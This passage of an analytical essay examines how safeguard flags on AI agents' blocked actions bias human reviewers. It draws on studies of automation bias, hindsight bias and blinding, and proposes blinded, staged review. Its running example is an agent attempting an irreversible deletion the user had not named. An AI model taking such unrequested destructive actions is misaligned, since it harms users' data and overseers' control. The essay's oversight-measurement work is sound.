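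His argument shows that reviewers are not biased merely because they raise an estimate after a flag, but they can still make two kinds of error. They can give the flag more weight than the safeguard's accuracy supports, for example by carrying over the 94% from a staged test, and they can fail to tell which flagged actions are harmful. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a way to measure such errors by comparing people with a rational decision maker who faces the same task. It separates the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Reviewers who marked 160 of the 650 flagged actions as harmful at random would get the precision exactly right. But they would be expected to identify only about 39 of the harmful ones, which would mislead the company about which actions are dangerous.

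### When the company asks for an independent judgment

A reviewer can also give the flag the right weight and still make an error, if the company wanted a judgment made without it. Forensic scientists have debated a similar case. DNA analysis is more reliable than fingerprint analysis, so an examiner who knows that the DNA matched the suspect will tend to reach more accurate conclusions about a smudged print. But the court hears both results and treats them as independent evidence. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, calls this the criminalist's paradox, because information that improves the examiner's accuracy can make the court more likely to err.

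Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist’s Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, use the case to argue against the popular philosophical principle that one should always take all the available relevant evidence into account. Knowing the DNA result improves the examiner's judgment, but the judge then counts the DNA twice. Sikorski and Gebharter quote the psychologist Kukucka, who observes that an untrained person could be respectably accurate by repeating whatever the DNA suggested, and that calling this person a fingerprint expert would be absurd. They concede that nobody has tested empirically how such influence affects verdicts, although a simulation study supports the worry.

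The 650 flagged actions illustrate the double counting. An independent reviewer who correctly judges 90% of the harmful actions and 90% of the harmless ones would judge 144 harmful actions and 49 harmless ones to be harmful. A flagged action that this reviewer calls harmful would have a 75% chance of being harmful. A reviewer who repeats the flag would call all 650 harmful, and the chance would remain 24.6%. If the company mistook the second reviewer for the first, it would wrongly triple its estimate.

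A security team that has to decide tonight whether to shut down an agent should use the flag along with all the other evidence. But to measure the safeguard's precision or count the harms it prevented, the company needs reviewers who leave the flag out of their judgments.

### An exact test for flag-induced bias

Asking reviewers whether they ignored the flag will not show whether they did. Thompson reviews research on how poorly people know what influences them. In one experiment, shoppers comparing four pairs of socks tended to judge the pair on the far right the best. They denied that its position had mattered and credited the quality of the socks. Baron and Hershey's students also wrongly believed they had ignored the results of operations.

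The test is a comparison. Reviewers judge the same action on the same evidence, some with the flag and some without, after the company has asked all of them for a judgment independent of any flag. If $\hat p_i^{\,F}$ is the average probability of harm that reviewers give action $i$ when they see the flag, and $\hat p_i^{\,0}$ the average from those who don't, the bias over $n$ actions is

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat p_i^{\,F} - \hat p_i^{\,0}\right) .$$

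This gives a way to measure the $f$ from the section on near misses. The company should assign reviewers to the two versions at random. No reviewer should see both versions of an action, because people remember and repeat their earlier answers.

Reviewers need to be asked to judge independently of the flag. Otherwise, those who believe a flag may sensibly raise their estimates, even if the experimenter attached the flags at random. Fischhoff's students likewise had some reason to believe his false reports. Once reviewers have been asked to ignore the flag, any average difference it makes to their estimates is an error, however accurate the safeguard is.

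The two versions should contain the same evidence. The safeguard's stated reason may remind a reviewer of facts they had missed, so the facts in it should appear in both versions or in neither. The comparison version should not mention flags. Saying that the safeguard raised none could lower reviewers' estimates and make the bias look larger than it is, because in the illustrative figures an unflagged action has only a 0.4% chance of being harmful.

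Suppose reviewers of `exports_old` average 15% without the flag and 25% with it. If the company asked for their best estimate using everything they knew, the ten-point increase could be too large, too small or about right, depending on what information the safeguard had. If it asked them to judge independently of the flag, the whole increase is flag-induced bias.

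## How far flags shift human judgment in experiments and in use

Nobody appears to have published a test in which reviewers judge the same agent actions with and without a flag. Researchers have made that comparison with other material, including Wikipedia edits, chest X-rays and mammograms. In most of these studies, people's judgments shifted towards the machine's output even when it was wrong, which is called automation bias. In one study, false flags had the opposite effect.

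### Wikipedia edits on either side of a threshold

The largest study, *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021), examined RCFilters, a tool in everyday use that helps Wikipedia's volunteers find bad edits. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that each edit is damaging. When this estimate passes a threshold, the tool marks the edit with a coloured dot for "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging". Volunteers can then revert the edit, which restores the page to its earlier state.

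Flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, so simply comparing the two would reveal little about the flag's effect. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. They kept only edits whose scores fell within 0.03 of a threshold and fitted a trend on each side. Edits with nearly the same score should be nearly equal in quality, and the thresholds were arbitrary and had moved over time. If the share of reverted edits jumps at the threshold, the flag is the likely cause.

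The data came from 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. An edit counted as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the probability of a revert rose from about 6% to 17%, and at "likely damaging" from about 25% to 47%. At "very likely damaging" it rose from about 73% to 80%, but that figure is less reliable because bots on some editions revert edits above that threshold.

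The jump depended on who had made the edit. People can edit Wikipedia without an account. Editors who have an account can create a profile page, and most committed editors do so early on.

| Editor | Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account | Maybe damaging | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Account | Maybe damaging | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| No account | Likely damaging | 33.5% | 50.2% |
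| Account | Likely damaging | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Account, no profile page | Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Account and profile page | Maybe damaging | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Volunteers already distrusted people without accounts, and a flag raised that distrust less than it raised distrust of account holders. Among account holders the pattern reversed, and a flag raised distrust more for newcomers without a profile page than for established editors. The suspicion a flag adds therefore depends on whom it flags. If its effect on reviewers of stopped actions also varies with the action, $f$ could be small for a deletion that already looks reckless and large for a routine upload, or the other way round.

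Two effects could explain these jumps. A flag makes an edit easier to notice, and it may also change what a volunteer thinks of the edit after reading it. Suppose volunteers read half of the edits just below the "likely damaging" threshold and nearly all of those just above it, and revert half of those they read. The revert rate would rise from 25% to nearly 50%, about what TeBlunthuis and colleagues found, even if the flag didn't change anyone's opinion of an edit. Their data show which edits volunteers reverted but not which they read, so the study can't separate the two effects. A reviewer of stopped actions opens every case on the list, so only the effect on opinion is relevant, and it could account for anything from none of the jump to all of it.

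TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested whether flags led volunteers to revert good edits by counting how many reverts a third editor later undid. For edits by people without accounts, the share undone fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely damaging". It did not clearly change at "maybe damaging", or at any threshold for account holders without a profile page. The researchers take the fall as evidence that flags helped volunteers revert the right edits.

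The smaller share of disputed reverts is weaker evidence than it looks. Flags also made reverts more common, so the number of disputed reverts rose. Out of 1,000 edits near the "likely damaging" threshold by people without accounts, volunteers would revert 335 without the flag, and other editors would undo about 10 of those reverts. With the flag, volunteers would revert 502, and other editors would undo about 14. Those other editors could also have seen the flag, so leaving a revert in place isn't an independent judgment that it was right.

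### X-rays with false labels

An experiment can remove the effect of visibility by making everyone look at every case. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (a different group from the one that reviewed hindsight bias) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologist said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

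The first session had no AI. In the other three, radiologists believed they were testing different AI programs, but a member of the research team had chosen every result. The word "Abnormal" or "Normal" appeared on the image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The results were right for 78 X-rays, but four patients with cancer were labelled "Normal" and eight healthy patients were labelled "Abnormal". In one session the experimenter said the AI results would not be kept on file, and in the other two that they would be. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area on X-rays labelled "Abnormal".

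| Session | Healthy patients wrongly labelled "Abnormal" whom radiologists sent for a scan | Cancer patients wrongly labelled "Normal" whom radiologists did not send |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result kept on file | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The false labels changed decisions a great deal, and the direction of the change matters for stopped actions. The radiologists also did better with the AI when its results were right, so a measure of overall performance could have hidden the problem.

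The study is small. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one of the six radiologists, who had guessed that the experimenter might be studying his or her behaviour. The other five each judged eight falsely flagged X-rays, giving 40 judgments per session. The 95% interval for the 51.4% is 19% to 82%. All six readers were co-authors of the paper and worked at one institution, although they did not know the study's real purpose when they read the X-rays. According to the abstract, every comparison with the session without AI was statistically significant, but the rise in unnecessary scans in the session with boxes narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.052).

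Another weakness is that the session without AI always came first, so radiologists might have become more cautious or more relaxed after seeing the X-rays once, regardless of the labels. But a general change in caution would have led to more scans for everyone or fewer for everyone. The radiologists instead ordered more scans for patients falsely labelled "Abnormal" and fewer for those falsely labelled "Normal", which is hard to explain without the labels.

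*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiologists' society RSNA, describes a similar experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Cologne. Radiologists read mammograms with suggested scores on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped at every level of expertise. According to HealthITAnalytics, even the experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% to 45.5%.

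### Mammograms on which false flags lowered suspicion

A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), partly contradicts these findings. The researchers recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, and the same 60 with a commercial AI system six weeks later. The system marked any region it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The researchers had chosen cases on which the system often failed. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked at least one region on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

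On the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) fell from 71% to 39%, or from 10 of the 14 to between 5 and 6. This agrees with the X-ray study. On the mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged, the median reader's specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%, or from 3 of the 14 to between 5 and 6. Readers were therefore less likely to recall a healthy woman when they saw these false flags.

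AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full paper published in *Radiology* in July 2026, describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. With AI, only two did, although the system had marked three areas.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that Taib's readers recalled fewer women the second time, whatever the AI showed. That would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers and raise specificity on the false flags, as happened. Practice may have caused the change, since everyone read without AI first. Such a shift can't explain the X-ray results, because there the two kinds of false label moved decisions in opposite directions. One could test whether it explains the mammogram results by comparing how often, in the two readings, readers recalled women whose cancers the AI had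 correctly marked. If recalls fell there too, the AI's false flags probably had little to do with the higher specificity.

The flags also differed in form, since the X-ray labels gave only a verdict, "Abnormal", while the mammography system gave scores. On the normal mammogram in the example, the three marked areas had scores of 35, 35 and 10. A reader who suspected cancer may have been reassured by a score of 10, even though the mark was technically a false alarm. Readers may also have been reassured when the AI marked a different part of the breast from the one that worried them.

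The mammography system also had a higher share of false alarms, with 14 of 40 (35%) on Taib's test set compared with 8 of 49 (16%) in the X-ray study. Bernstein's radiologists had also heard that each program performed well, so they had more reason to believe the flags. Even without AI, Taib's readers wrongly recalled 79% of the women it falsely flagged, so their error rate on these women could fall much further than it could rise.

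In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first reader was either an AI or a radiologist, and a second reader made the final decision. The AI alone would have recalled 28.5% of healthy women, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists who read first. After the second reading, the recall rate was 20.5% when the AI read first and 16.4% when a radiologist did. If the two sets of cases were equally hard, the second readers rejected many of the AI's extra false alarms but let some through.

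A safeguard that reports "blocked: irreversible deletion" resembles the X-ray label more than the mammography score, so the X-ray study is probably the better guide to `exports_old`, though it is small. A safeguard that displays a risk score might affect reviewers differently, and a low score could make them less worried than no score at all.

A company's measured precision would depend heavily on which of the two studies better described its reviewers. The illustrative safeguard from the previous section flagged 160 harmful actions and 490 harmless ones, so its true precision is 24.6%. Suppose reviewers who don't know about the flags recognise every harmful action but wrongly call 10% of the harmless ones harmful. They would measure a precision of 32%. In the X-ray session where the AI result was deleted, a false label multiplied the odds of a wrong call by about 3.9. If flags had the same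 effect on these reviewers, they would call 30% of the harmless actions harmful and measure a precision of 47%. In the mammography study, the odds fell to about 0.42 of their former value. With that effect, the reviewers would call 4.5% of the harmless actions harmful and measure a precision of 28%. Nobody knows whether either factor applies to agents' actions, but the example shows why even the sign of $f$ matters.

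### Suggestions from a colleague and from a machine

A flag may sway reviewers because a machine raised it, or simply because someone did. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's five-part exercise, with each part already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of five out of ten. The suggested mark was too harsh in one version, where four parts were correct and the fair mark was eight, and too lenient in the other, where one part was correct and the fair mark was two. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or an algorithm, and measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

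According to Silicon Canals' account of the trial, 1,339 teachers took part. In the harsh version, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark when the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 points from it when the suggestion came from an algorithm. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics gave an estimated difference of 0.30 points (*p* = 0.003). In the lenient version, the average distances were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an algorithm, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

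Teachers could have found the fair mark by counting the correct answers, but they missed it by more than a point regardless of who had suggested the mark of five. Silicon Canals concludes that they "anchored hard" on the suggested mark. They may have, but nobody in the trial marked an exercise without a suggestion, so the trial can't show how much of the error came from the suggestion. Some teachers may mark generously, which would also fit the larger errors in the lenient version.

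Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, overstates the result. The algorithm influenced teachers more than a human grader did only when its mark was harsh, and teachers rated it as less able and less fair than the human. The gap in perceived ability was smaller when the mark was harsh, which Goulas and colleagues interpret as teachers taking severity for a sign of competence. However, the teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, and those who had just let a suggested mark stand had a reason to think well of its source.

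If people do take severity as a sign of competence, a reviewer might defer more to a safeguard's block than to its decision to let an action through, because a flag is always the harsh verdict. The effect among teachers was small, though, at 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. The larger problem was that they missed the fair mark even when the wrong suggestion came from a colleague. A human colleague who marks a deletion as dangerous could bias the next reviewer nearly as much as a classifier does.

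### Who catches a machine's mistakes

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied what makes people correct an AI. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each worker checked ten tables, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which had wrong suggestions.

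Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made them more likely to accept suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher than the other workers', 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Workers who had viewed AI more favourably in an earlier survey missed more errors than sceptical workers. The sceptics rejected more correct suggestions but were more accurate overall. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no detectable difference, perhaps because it was small or the workers were already doing their best.

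The kind of error mattered much more than any of the experimental conditions. Workers corrected 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of mistakes that they had to understand the definitions to see. One suggestion was right, but recognising this required understanding a fine point of accounting, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

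Judging a blocked command is often closer to the last two cases than to a spelling mistake. A reviewer can easily see if a safeguard misread the directory name, but may need to know how the backup system works to recognize a false alarm. By these figures, a reviewer may be good at catching a safeguard's careless mistakes but poor at catching its mistakes of understanding. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so some of the difficulty may come from the tables rather than the AI.

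### Why people follow flags

Researchers offer several explanations for why people follow a wrong flag. These explanations lead to different predictions about where judgment should shift most, so they matter to anyone who wants to reduce the shift.

One possible explanation is that people anchor on the flag. This fits the teachers, who had a mark to start from, and could also explain why the two radiology studies differ. "Abnormal" is a high starting point, while a score of 10 out of 100 is a low one that may have pulled down the estimate of a reader who already thought the mammogram suspicious. This is speculation, but it is easy to test by attaching different risk scores to the same stopped action. If reviewers' estimates follow the score, anchoring is at least part of the cause. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which anchoring was stronger when people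 had less time to decide.

A flag may also change what the reviewer looks for. The safeguard in the running example blocked the deletion of `exports_old` because it was irreversible and the user had not named the directory. A reviewer who checks those two claims will find both true, and may feel that the evidence confirms the flag. But the safeguard's reason leaves out the dates on the files, which, unlike those two claims, bear on whether the data were live.

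Eye-tracking gives some support for the idea that flags narrow attention. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports on an eye-tracking study in which AI drew attention to the suspicious areas more than to the breast as a whole. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers judged 150 mammography examinations with and without AI, and their overall accuracy was higher with it. Narrower attention can therefore be useful when the AI marks the right place, but it does harm when the cancer is somewhere else.

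The results with boxes in the X-ray study are evidence against selective search. A box shows the radiologist where to look for confirmation, so under selective search it should have led to more unnecessary scans than the label alone. It led to slightly fewer, 80.5% compared with 86.0%, though the difference could be chance and the session with boxes always came last. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the box left radiologists with more attention for the other X-rays. A box can also help a radiologist reject a false flag by giving them a specific place to check.

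People may also follow flags to save effort. In the mammography study, readers' eyes paused on 0.44 points per second when the AI had missed a cancer, compared with 0.47 without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues describing this as "reduced search effort". But the rate fell by only about 6% while sensitivity nearly halved, so fewer pauses are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Flags can also create work. Readers took a median of 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas.

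Which answer is easier for reviewers of stopped actions will depend on the form. A reviewer may only need to tick a box to agree that the deletion was dangerous, but calling it a false alarm may require showing that no program reads from the directory and then writing a justification. Beck's workers agreed more often when disagreeing took extra work. A company could ask for the same written explanation with either answer.

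The last explanation is that reviewers don't want a written record of overruling a warning that turns out to be right. If a reviewer calls the attempt to delete `exports_old` harmless and a similar deletion destroys the billing data a month later, the log will contain the flag, the reviewer's name and the wrong answer. But if the reviewer agrees with a false alarm, probably nobody will ever notice.

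Keeping the AI's results on file seems to have influenced Bernstein's radiologists. They sent 86.0% of the falsely flagged patients for a scan when they believed the results would be kept, compared with 80.5% when they believed the results would be deleted (*p* = 0.03), a difference of about two scans in 40 judgments. Missed cancers also rose, from 26.7% to 33.0%, but that rise was not statistically significant. Compared with the session without AI, unnecessary scans rose by 35 percentage points when the radiologists expected the results to be kept and by 29 points when they expected them to be deleted, so the record accounts for about a sixth of the increase. Its effect may be larger in real work, because the radiologists knew they were in a study and faced no lawsuit.

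These experiments directly varied two of the possible explanations, the record and the burden of disagreeing. Neither had a large effect, so most of the shift must come from something else. Anchoring, selective search and ordinary trust are all candidates. The radiologists had heard that the program was good, and it was right on 87% of the X-rays, so some of their deference could be reasonable in the sense that the previous section describes.

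These explanations may all apply at once, since a reviewer can start from the flag, check only its stated reason and then hesitate to contradict it in writing. A company could test whether the record affects its own reviewers. It could tell a random half of them that the form will store their answer beside the safeguard's verdict and the other half that it will store only a total, then compare how often each half calls a flagged action harmless.

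### When false alarms teach people to dismiss flags

Reviewers may also stop taking a safeguard's flags seriously after checking many of them and finding that most are false. This could make $f$ negative, in which case the company would undercount the harms prevented. The near-miss experiments hint at this effect, since people who recalled a false alarm were less careful afterwards than people who recalled a near miss.

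According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues think that readers may dismiss false flags, and they recommend that developers focus on reducing missed cancers instead. Readers' eyes paused for slightly less time on falsely flagged mammograms than on the same mammograms without AI (0.54 seconds compared with 0.56), which Taib and colleagues describe as "a quicker, more superficial review". This is a concern even when the reader reaches the right answer, because the same habit could lead them to dismiss a true flag. The data don't show how often that happened.

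People may also be too quick to stop trusting a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than humans overall. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study that AuntMinnie covered, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe notes that the AI alone did better than the readers using it, and suggests that they could have trusted it more.

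Yet Beck's own experiment found no such reaction. Half of the workers first saw three wrong suggestions and the other half saw three correct ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how often they rejected later suggestions. People have to find out that a flag was false before they can learn to distrust it. Some workers may not have noticed that the first three suggestions were wrong, since workers as a whole got only about two-thirds of the later cases right.

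Reviewers of stopped actions differ in how often they learn whether a flag was right. Those who can open directories and check which programs read from them will regularly discover false alarms, but those who judge uploads and messages whose effects nobody can inspect will almost never find out, and may keep trusting a safeguard that is usually wrong. The same safeguard could therefore produce a positive $f$ for uploads and a negative one for deletions. In that case, a company that measured the bias only on deletions, where the answers are easy to check, would apply the wrong correction to other actions.

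Chance can produce the same effect within one team. With a precision of 24.6%, a reviewer has about a 6% chance that their first ten flags are all false, so about three people in a team of fifty would start that way. If those three knew nothing about the safeguard beforehand, the urn formula would put the probability that their next flag is right at 1/12, or about 8%. They would be reasoning correctly from what they had seen, but their estimate would be about a third of the safeguard's actual precision.

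## Blinding: hiding the flag and the aftermath from reviewers

A flag can raise one reviewer's estimate and lower another's, so a company can't correct its count of prevented harms by subtracting a fixed amount. It has to keep the flag, and the knowledge that nothing happened, from affecting reviewers' judgments. The company can try asking reviewers to correct themselves, which is easier. Blinding, which means withholding this information until the reviewer has given an answer, takes more work.

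### Asking reviewers to correct themselves

Fischhoff told people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but this barely reduced hindsight bias, and warnings have done no better. A recent experiment is more encouraging. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues gave 52 first-year psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who work with offenders half a page about a young man who had murdered his mother. Participants rated the risk, from 0 to 100, that he would reoffend after his release. One group read only this account. A second group also read that he later committed a violent offence. A third group read about the later offence too, but was told to ignore it when rating the risk because nobody could have known about it at the time.

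Reading about the later offence produced significant hindsight bias in the students, and the instruction was effective against it. The professionals showed no significant bias, but each group had only 13 to 22 people. If the professionals had a bias of the average size that Guilbault and colleagues found, comparing the 14 who had not read about the offence with the 22 who had would detect it only about one time in five. More of the professionals also knew about cognitive biases (85%, compared with 37% of the students), which may have protected them.

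According to a 1994 paper by Wilson and Brekke, which Weber and colleagues cite, people can correct a bias only if they want to, know its direction and size, and are able to adjust by that amount. A reviewer of `exports_old` may want to be fair but can't tell whether the flag has raised their estimate by ten points or the harmless ending has lowered it by five.

Paying reviewers for accuracy only motivates them to be accurate. Beck's bonus made no detectable difference to workers who checked an AI's suggestions. A company also has to know the right answer to reward accuracy, and for most stopped actions it doesn't. It could reward agreement with colleagues instead, but if all of them know about the flag, it may be rewarding a shared bias.

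The most common recommendation against hindsight bias is to "consider the opposite", or look for reasons why things might have turned out differently. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) had 194 neuropsychologists read a case history and estimate the probabilities of three diagnoses, some without knowing the answer and others after being told that a particular diagnosis was correct. *When Debiasing Backfires*, by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, cites this paper, despite its title, among those showing that the exercise can reduce hindsight bias but not eliminate it.

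The exercise can also make the bias worse. When Sanna and colleagues asked people for two or ten ways the Gurkha war could have ended differently, they had no comparison group that knew the result but listed no alternatives. They added one in a second experiment, with 79 students. All the students estimated how likely the reported winner's victory had been, and those who knew the result had to answer as if they did not.

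| What the students knew and did | Average probability of the reported victory |
|---|---|
| Did not know the result | 48.3% |
| Knew the result, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Knew the result, listed 2 thoughts | 54.3% |
| Knew the result, listed 10 thoughts | 68.0% |

Students who had to list ten thoughts managed 8.8 on average and found the task harder than those who had to list two, which fits the idea that the difficulty misled them. Listing two thoughts may have helped a little, but the 54.3% did not differ significantly from the groups above it in the table. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports the same backfire with thoughts about a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. The backfire disappeared when participants blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

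A review form could therefore ask for one or two reasons why the deletion might have been harmless, rather than every reason the reviewer can think of. For `exports_old`, the directory's name is an obvious one. This takes almost no effort, but the benefit is probably small. It is also unclear which opposite the reviewer should consider, because the flag suggests that the deletion was dangerous and the aftermath suggests that it was not.

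### A blinded review of the deletion

In a blinded review, reviewers don't have to know how much the flag or the aftermath has swayed them. The company saves a copy of the evidence as it stood when the agent issued the command, then removes anything that would reveal either one. The reviewer records a judgment, then sees the flag and the aftermath and logs any change of mind, though every stage of this process has complications.

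For `exports_old`, the frozen evidence would include the user's request, the agent's earlier commands and their output, and the directory listing with its dates. The company should also keep a separate file of facts the agent had not looked up, such as which programs had recently opened files in the directory and when the last backup ran. The company should save all of this immediately, because someone alarmed by the block might repair the backup the next morning, and a reviewer who inspected the server a month later would then judge a safer deletion than the one the agent attempted.

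The simplest way to hide the flag is to end the log just after the delete command. This removes the block message, the safeguard's reason and any score, and the agent's reaction, such as a remark that it will clear temporary files instead. Traces can remain elsewhere, such as in a queue named "blocked actions" or a ticket title that quotes the safeguard. Someone other than the reviewer should prepare the file and check it for such traces.

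Medical researchers have used a similar procedure on published papers. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues blanked out the results in the text, tables and graphs of clinical trial PDFs so that they would not influence the people scoring the trials' weaknesses. They report that no scorer saw the results by accident.

Redaction can't blind the security engineer who handled the alert, because they already know about the flag, so the choice of reviewer matters as much as the file. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, looked at 125 trials that needed someone to assess the result and in which some of the people involved knew who had received which treatment. The assessor was reported as blinded in 26% of the trials. The figure was 24% when the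 assessor was a physician or carer, but 71% when it was an independent person with no other role in the patient's care. A company could similarly send its files to engineers on another team, who know the systems but don't receive the alerts.

Hiding the aftermath means removing notes such as "no impact", reports that the server regained space, and any later comments by colleagues. Descriptions of imagined harm should also be removed, since they may make the harm seem more likely. Ending the log at the command removes some of this material, but the ticket and any summary need a separate check.

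The reviewer then estimates the probability of harm and its severity, and the company locks the answers. The form should allow "impossible to judge from this file" as an answer. Locking matters because bias is hard to remove later. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a review of the practice in medicine, concludes that no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias once it has entered a study. A company can measure the average effect of flags by experiment, but it can't tell from the average which judgments the flags changed.

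The company should reveal the rest in stages, because it needs answers to different questions. In the table's example, an investigation finds the billing program but can't establish whether the backup works.

| The reviewer sees | Estimated chance of permanent loss | What the company uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| The request, the listing and the agent's log up to the command | 15% | Judging how risky the attempt was |
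| Also the billing program's nightly use of the directory | 50% | Counting the harm prevented and measuring precision |
| Also the flag, the block and the aftermath | 50% | Finding oversights and tracking the flag's influence |

The reviewer gave the 15% estimate before learning that the billing program had been discovered, so the discovery can't distort it. The 50% estimate properly includes the discovery, and adds €20,000 to the total (half of the €40,000 it would cost to rebuild the records) instead of €6,000. The investigator should not know about the flag either, or should at least look equally hard for signs of danger and signs of safety.

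Suppose the reviewer raises the estimate from 50% to 65% after seeing the flag and explains that "the safeguard must have had a reason". The company should keep the 50% for its count. The decision is harder if the reviewer explains that the safeguard's stated reason includes a failed backup job, which was in the file but easy to miss. This is a real correction, but a flag prompts people to look again for signs of danger, not signs of safety, so accepting every such correction would let the flag influence the total. The company could instead give the file to a new blinded reviewer with a neutral list of the main facts, including the failed backup.

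### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists call this kind of procedure sequential unmasking. It suits work in which the examiner needs the potentially biasing information. An analyst can't decide whether DNA from a crime scene matches a suspect without seeing the suspect's profile. But crime-scene samples are often faint or mixed with other people's DNA, so the analyst also has to decide which signals are real. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may be more inclined to accept a faint signal that fits it.

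Under sequential unmasking, the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and writes down which signals are real before seeing the suspect's profile and comparing the two. The analyst also records any later change to that interpretation and the reason for it, so that a court or another expert can judge whether the suspect's profile prompted the change.

This can resolve most of the criminalist's paradox. The court gets the first interpretation as independent evidence, and the investigators can still use everything the laboratory knows. A company would use the blinded estimates to help measure the safeguard, and its security team could use the final estimates to decide what to do about the agent.

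The order helps only if reviewers can make a judgment from the early material. A DNA analyst can interpret the sample without the suspect's profile, and the reviewer of `exports_old` can estimate the risk without the flag. Nobody appears to have tested the procedure on agents' stopped actions.

### Blinded and non-blinded assessors in the same trials

Clinical trials provide the most extensive measurements of what blinding achieves. The nurse who applies a new wound dressing knows which dressing the patient had, but someone who doesn't know can judge afterwards whether the wound has healed. A few trials have used both blinded and unblinded assessors on the same patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues searched for such trials and obtained usable results from 21, with 4,391 patients. Most of the trials tested surgery or another procedure, and most of the judgments were subjective, such as how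 severe a patient's angina was.

For each trial, the researchers calculated an odds ratio, the odds of a bad result in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group. A value below 1 means the treatment seems to help. They then divided the odds ratio from the non-blinded assessors by the one from the blinded assessors. The average of this ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the non-blinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 36%. Researchers later combined such trials with newer ones published up to 2024 and found an average exaggeration of 29% across 43 trials (interval 8% to 45%).

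Misjudging a few patients was enough to produce this difference. Blinded and non-blinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference in estimated benefit. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and blinded assessors find unhealed wounds in 25 of the treated patients and 40 of the others. The odds ratio is 0.50. If non-blinded assessors count seven of the 25 as healed, the odds ratio falls to 0.33, and the benefit looks a third larger.

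A company could therefore find that blinded and ordinary reviewers agree on most cases and still have a biased total. In the illustrative figures from earlier, a safeguard flags 650 actions, of which 160 are harmful. If the flag leads reviewers to wrongly count 3% of the 650 as harmful, that adds about 20 harms and overstates the count by about 12%.

The 36% figure doesn't carry over to a count of prevented harms. Non-blinded assessors recorded 35% fewer bad results among treated patients and 18% fewer among the others. Because a trial compares its groups, leniency towards both partly cancels out. A company that adds up harms has no comparison group, so any shared leniency or severity affects its total in full.

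### Comparisons between different trials

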